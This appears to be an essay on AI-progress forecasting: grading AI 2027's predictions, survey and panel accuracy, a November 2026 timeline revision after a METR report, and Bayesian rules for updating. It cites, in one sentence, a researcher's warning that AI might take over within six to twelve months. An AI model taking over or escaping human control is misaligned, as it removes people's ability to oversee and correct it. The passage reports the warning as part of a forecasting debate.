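These dates assume that reality follows the scenario's path, only more slowly, which is doubtful for the later stages. If the feedback loop from AI research is weaker than in the scenario, progress could keep pace until 2027 and then fall far behind.

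### How AI 2027 has done

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that overall progress was running at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 had predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected compute and staff to grow more slowly in later years, so they placed the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030, up to a year later than the 65% pace alone would imply. In August, with more data, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to 70–90%.

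The February figure depends on how one averages. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about compute, which was mostly on pace. The mean of all 15 was 75% and the median 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo instead averaged within categories first, so that compute counted as one category among several, and got 58–66%. They reasonably chose this method because they are much less certain about what a given amount of compute can do than about how much there will be. The compute predictions have a large effect on the overall mean. If all seven were exactly on pace, the other eight must have averaged only 53%.

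Part of the rise between February and August came from a change in method. The forecasters dropped some older predictions, including those about benchmark scores in mid-2025, where the scenario had done badly. They also began to grade AI's speedup of research separately for public and internal models.

| Subject | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
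| OpenAI's annualized revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Leading US company's lead over its US rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| China's lag behind the best US models, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 7 months |
| China's government merges its AI projects, mid-2026 | Yes | No sign of it |
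| Leading company can keep out major criminal hacking groups, mid-2026 | Yes | Probably not |

The largest error, according to the August grading, was about public opinion. The scenario expected many more people to see AI as an important issue, but the survey the forecasters had chosen showed no increase. They think AI has become more prominent and that they may have picked a poor measure. Forecasters can blame the measure after any miss, which is a good reason to choose two or three measures at the start.

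AI's speedup of research also looked far behind schedule because the forecast's starting estimate was too high. The AI Futures Project explained that it had overestimated the speedup in early 2025 because METR had not yet published its finding that AI slowed experienced programmers down. By the end of 2025, the project's estimate had risen only to the level it had originally assumed for early 2025.

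A forecast's score can depend a lot on which version someone grades. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve that the forecasters had published by mistake.

Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the scenario's descriptive passages to be on pace. Some of these were easy predictions, and the two admitted that one, about how companies train models to follow a written specification, was already true when the scenario came out. Others are nearly impossible to grade. One reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* commented that until something goes wrong, nobody can check a claim that a model is aligned.

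The authors graded their own work, but they published the predictions and resolutions in a spreadsheet, so critics can weight them differently. The results suggest only that events through mid-2026 moved in roughly the direction of the scenario, but somewhat more slowly. They are weak evidence about whether the second half of the scenario will prove accurate, because nearly all the graded predictions concern inputs, benchmarks and revenue.

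### How panels and surveys did

The tournament that included the Olympiad question had 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved by 2025. Four of those 38 were about AI, one on the Olympiad and three on benchmarks. Across these four, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%.

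All four results came out as they did largely because language models improved faster than expected. Counted as a single surprise, they favor the experts by about 3 to 1. If they were independent, they would favor the experts by about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios between the groups' probabilities.

Both groups were also too optimistic about green technology. They were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions, so the superforecasters' weakness was specific to AI. The individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that extended current trends. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, but even it did not clearly beat the rule.

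People who follow AI closely did better on 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the forecasts of 421 respondents to AI Digest's survey, most of whom found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Half expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for benchmarks were mostly close to the actual results, and their forecast for the very hard FrontierMath problems was almost exact.

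Respondents did worse at forecasting the consequences. OpenAI rated its models' risk level in several areas, and the survey asked whether the ratings would rise. The median respondent gave probabilities of 60%, 30% and 65% for the three areas where the question could be resolved, and all three ratings rose. The average Brier score is 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. The 30% forecast was for help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, where respondents had underestimated how much AI could assist people without expertise.

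The Forecasting Research Institute has run a larger panel, LEAP, since 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved, and that earlier models had each solved just one. The forecast was still about five years too slow, but scores on small tests tend to jump suddenly.

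The most comprehensive comparison is *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The table combines some of its examples with results from AI Digest's survey.

| Question | Who forecast it | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified score, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 88% | 80.9% |
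| Cybersecurity competition tasks solved, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 62% | 82% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 2% | About 0.6% |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | LEAP panelists | About 3 hours | Reached in April |
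| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

The last row comes from AI Impacts' survey of more than 1,000 researchers, which asked about problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. These are seven problems chosen in 2000, each with a million-dollar prize. AI appears to have solved one of them, though formal validation could take several years, and within weeks it had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Few people predicted the result, but Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, did so in July 2025.

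Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most and experts somewhat less, while those who were too optimistic were mainly leaders of AI companies. He thinks that what these leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months. That error is small for a six-month forecast, but at the same ratio, something forecast within two years could take up to six years.

His own forecasts were higher than most but still too low on benchmarks. In August 2025 he expected a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 94% by September 2026. He gives two reasons. It was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also expected scores to rise by similar amounts each year, but going from 2% to 4% tends to take about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

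His comparison is weighted toward benchmarks, revenue and mathematics, where results mostly exceeded forecasts. But forecasters overestimated public concern, and those who expected little effect on GDP or employment by now have been right. Moving every date earlier would therefore change some forecasts that were not too slow.

### What a good score says about later years

There is little sign so far that people who were right about 2025 are more likely to be right about 2030. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risks. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected them later.

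People who expect AGI at very different dates can still expect similar benchmark scores. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree mainly about how much benchmark scores reveal about progress toward AGI, so next year's scores can't settle the disagreement. Near-term questions mostly test whether inputs raise capabilities. They don't yet test how strongly automated research feeds back into progress, or whether skill at AI research leads to skill at everything else.

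A long forecast can also fail because one input is wrong, even when the others are good. Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, reviewed Cotra's 2020 report and found that its predictions of spending and chip prices were fairly accurate. But it assumed that algorithms would improve 30% a year, and they improved about 200% a year. Over five years, the assumed rate gives a 3.7-fold gain, while the actual rate gives a 243-fold gain. Someone who had scored the report only on spending and chip prices would have trusted its forecast date too much.

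A good record still justifies some trust, especially on questions close to the ones that matter. A forecaster who correctly predicted coding uplift for two years deserves more trust about AC than one who correctly predicted chip sales. The 2022 tournament will provide a better test in 2030, when its eight-year questions resolve. In one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%.

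### From 2028 to 2030 and back

The AI Futures Project has published its forecasters' dates often enough to show how the forecasters respond to evidence. The medians below are for AGI, which the project equates with Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). The April 2026 figures come from applying the project's reported shift of about a year and a half.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons for the change |
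|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Corrections to the model; METR's finding that AI slowed programmers |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Events slower than AI 2027; early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Little change |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons; better coding agents |
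| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | New methods and data |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The range in the last row covers all the forecasters in the update. Kokotajlo's forecast ended close to where it had started. Lifland, who had given 2035 as his median a year earlier, now put at least a 35% chance on the next 14 months. Much of the 2025 shift to later dates came from changes to the model rather than news about AI.

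The revisions look less balanced over a longer period. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row, from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031. Grace and colleagues found that AI researchers' collective even-odds date also moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart.

Forecasters also tend to move together. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that most people who changed their dates moved them earlier in 2023 and 2024 and later in 2025. Everyone it follows who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The AI 2027 authors moved their dates later during 2025, toward the 2032 date expected by the forecasting company FutureSearch, and then moved them about a year and a half earlier.

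The probability a forecaster gives an event today should equal the average of the probabilities that might replace it, weighted by how likely each one is. A forecaster who expects the next revision to raise the probability, on average, already has reason to raise it now.

A median forecast can move later even when nothing unexpected happens. If AGI had the same chance of arriving each year, given that it had not already arrived, the median would move one year later for every year without AGI. But Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years later in nine months, so the passage of time alone doesn't explain his 2025 revisions.

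A forecaster can as easily revise too much after one result as too little. Cotra, who placed third among the 421 people in AI Digest's survey, more than quadrupled her time horizon forecast for the end of 2026 after one noisy estimate, though she also cited impressive projects by AI agents. Her original range, from about 15 hours at the 20th percentile to about 40 hours at the 80th, included the figure METR reported in November.

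### The revision of November 2026

The AI Futures Project made its largest recent change to its forecast less than three months after an update that had barely moved its dates. Lifland and colleagues published the revision quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they warned that their modeling might contain errors.

METR's assessment of Anthropic implied a 1.7x AI-driven acceleration. AI 2027 had forecast that level for five months later, so on this measure progress was ahead of the scenario after trailing it all year.

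Next they checked their own model. Even in Kokotajlo's version, which predicted the fastest progress, the probability of an acceleration of at least 1.7x by November was below 4%. Anyone who makes many forecasts should occasionally see a surprise that large. But how much AI speeds up research is one of the model's central quantities, so an error there affects everything that follows from it.

They then set the model aside and extended several trends to the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).

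| Method | Date for SAR | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 | Simplified from the model that had just failed |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 | One company's own figures |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of capability | July or December 2027 | Depends on how much uplift there was a year ago |
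| Davidson's simple model of the feedback loop | During 2027 | Assumes that software alone can sustain the loop |
| Extend staff reports of labor uplift | Mid-2028 | Staff may exaggerate |

Most of these methods leave out any further speedup from automation, which would bring SAR forward.

Finally, they returned to the full model and kept only the simulations that had reached a 1.7x acceleration by November 2026. In those runs, the median date for SAR was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2x acceleration in May, the dates were later, because the runs then had to grow more slowly between the two months. All the forecasters concluded that SAR would probably arrive in 2027. Before that, even Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028.

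### What filtering does

Keeping only the runs that match an observation is a form of *Bayesian updating*, the standard rule for revising probabilities. The rule multiplies the probability of each possibility by how likely the observation would be if that possibility were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Each simulation run is one possibility, and its weight drops to zero unless it matches the observation.

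Suppose 1,500 of a model's 10,000 runs reach SAR by the end of 2027. If 400 runs match the new observation and 320 of those reach SAR by then, the forecast rises from 15% to 80%.

This treats the observation as exact, but METR would not have been surprised if the overall acceleration were only 1.3x, which would make AI's contribution about 1.2x. A better method gives partial weight to runs that come close to the observation. The following example uses invented numbers. In it, the model assigns a high probability to a small acceleration, and the measurement is noisy.

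| True AI-driven acceleration | Chance before METR's report | Chance of an estimate near 1.7x if true | Chance after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1.2x | 70% | 5% | 29% |
| About 1.4x | 26% | 25% | 54% |
| 1.7x or more | 4% | 50% | 17% |

The report makes a 1.7x acceleration four times as likely, but 1.4x is still the most likely value. Keeping only the runs with a 1.7x acceleration would have thrown out every run in the first two rows.

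That calculation trusts the model's original probabilities, which may be the wrong thing to trust after such a surprise. Suppose the forecasters had allowed a 10% chance that the model was badly wrong, and that in that case a 1.7x acceleration had a 40% chance instead of 4%. Once they observe 1.7x, the chance that the model is badly wrong rises to:

(10% × 40%) ÷ (10% × 40% + 90% × 4%) = 53%

The filtered runs should then get a little less than half the weight. If they give SAR an 80% chance by the end of 2027, and the forecaster would say 40% without the model, the combined forecast is 59%. The surprise is still good evidence for earlier dates, but it is also a reason to rely less on the model's estimate of how much earlier.

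Lifland and colleagues partly avoided the problem by also using simpler methods and adopting a later date than the filtered model gave. But the simpler methods overlap with the model. The extension of research taste is a reduced version of the full model, and the forecasters used the filtered runs to help decide which settings for the extension were plausible.

The surviving runs also have testable implications. In the median run, AI's research taste matched that of a median human researcher by September 2026. Early results from P-Zero Research on tasks with checkable answers give this some support, but METR's finding that models could not design a useful evaluation counts against it. A careful test of research taste on open-ended projects would show whether the filter had kept the right runs.

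### How others responded

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects the reactions. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, said that AI might take over within six to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Their views are closer than they look, because the dates are for different events and Christiano was warning of something that could happen, while Patel was stating what he expects.

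Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He agrees with the direction of the change but thinks many people should have made it months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal progress all along. The rule about average forecasts supports him. Suppose someone gave SAR a 40% chance, was 80% sure that METR would find a large acceleration, and would move to 60% if it did. Even if the opposite finding would have reduced the forecast to zero, the average is 48%, so 40% was already too low. This criticism doesn't apply to people who had not expected METR's finding.

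He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline and argues that a sound plan has to work whether it arrives that year or later.

Tadepalli makes the opposite complaint, that people's updates are suspiciously one-sided. METR's report alarmed some readers so much that they said they felt physically ill. Google DeepMind's return to the frontier and the low uplift reported by OpenAI's researchers both suggest a smaller effect from AI, and he thinks people have given them too little weight.

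This criticism of the AI Futures Project is only partly fair, since its forecasters moved their dates later several times in 2025. It applies better to November, when the project revised its dates outside its usual quarterly schedule, within days of a report that pointed toward faster progress. Evidence of faster progress often comes as a dramatic announcement, while evidence of slower progress tends to be a quarter in which little happens, so a forecaster who revises only after big news will hear more about acceleration than about delay.

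Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders are mainly updating on METR's judgment. This is reasonable, since people often rely on experts who have seen documents they haven't, but outsiders should update less than METR's staff did. For example, a reader might give SAR by the end of 2027 a 60% chance if they accepted METR's central estimate and a 15% chance if they didn't. If they have 60% confidence in that estimate, their forecast should be 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 15% = 42%.

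Revising forecasts in response to the same report also makes them fragile as a group. If dozens of people moved their forecasts to 2027 because of one METR report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself. If METR corrected its estimate, all of those forecasts would have to move back.

### Rules for revising

Forecasters can avoid several of these problems by deciding in advance how they will respond to new evidence. For example, they can list the possible results of a coming test and write down the forecast they would make after each. Suppose METR repeats its assessment in mid-2027, and a forecaster now gives SAR a 50% chance by the end of that year.

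| Overall acceleration METR finds | Chance of this result | Forecast for SAR afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 3x or more | 30% | 80% |
| 1.5x to 3x | 40% | 50% |
| Below 1.5x | 30% | 20% |

The weighted average is 50%, which matches the present forecast, as it should. If it were higher, the forecaster would have to either raise the present forecast or accept that some of the planned revisions are too large. In the table, the forecaster also commits to a specific result that would lengthen the forecast, which makes one-sided updating harder to hide.

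*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades Aschenbrenner's major predictions as three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. It also states in advance what evidence would reverse each grade. The clearly wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade.

Some other habits follow from the record:

- Revise on a fixed schedule as well as after major news, and record a decision to change nothing.
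- Keep each old forecast with its date, milestone, conditions and full range. A new median is not comparable with an old mode.
- Report separately how much of a change came from new evidence, from corrections to the model and from a different question.
- Name the assumption that failed. Redwood Research did this when it explained why it had underestimated AI on easily checked software tasks. "Progress was faster than expected" doesn't tell anyone what to fix.
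- Move only part of the way on a noisy or secret measurement, and the rest of the way if a second source confirms it.
- Compare the forecast's score with that of a simple trend. If the trend does better, the extra judgment is making the forecast worse.

Intermediate predictions, which Redwood Research found missing from Anthropic's forecast, are the most useful addition. The filtered model already supplies one, a 50% chance that SAR will exist by February 2027. Under a model that puts SAR around 2030, the chance is almost zero. If SAR doesn't exist by February 2027, the odds should shift about twofold toward the slower model. If the filtered model gave SAR a 90% chance of existing by the end of 2027, its absence at that point would bring the total shift to about tenfold. A company could build such a system secretly, so a forecaster should also decide now what evidence would show that it hasn't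 arrived.
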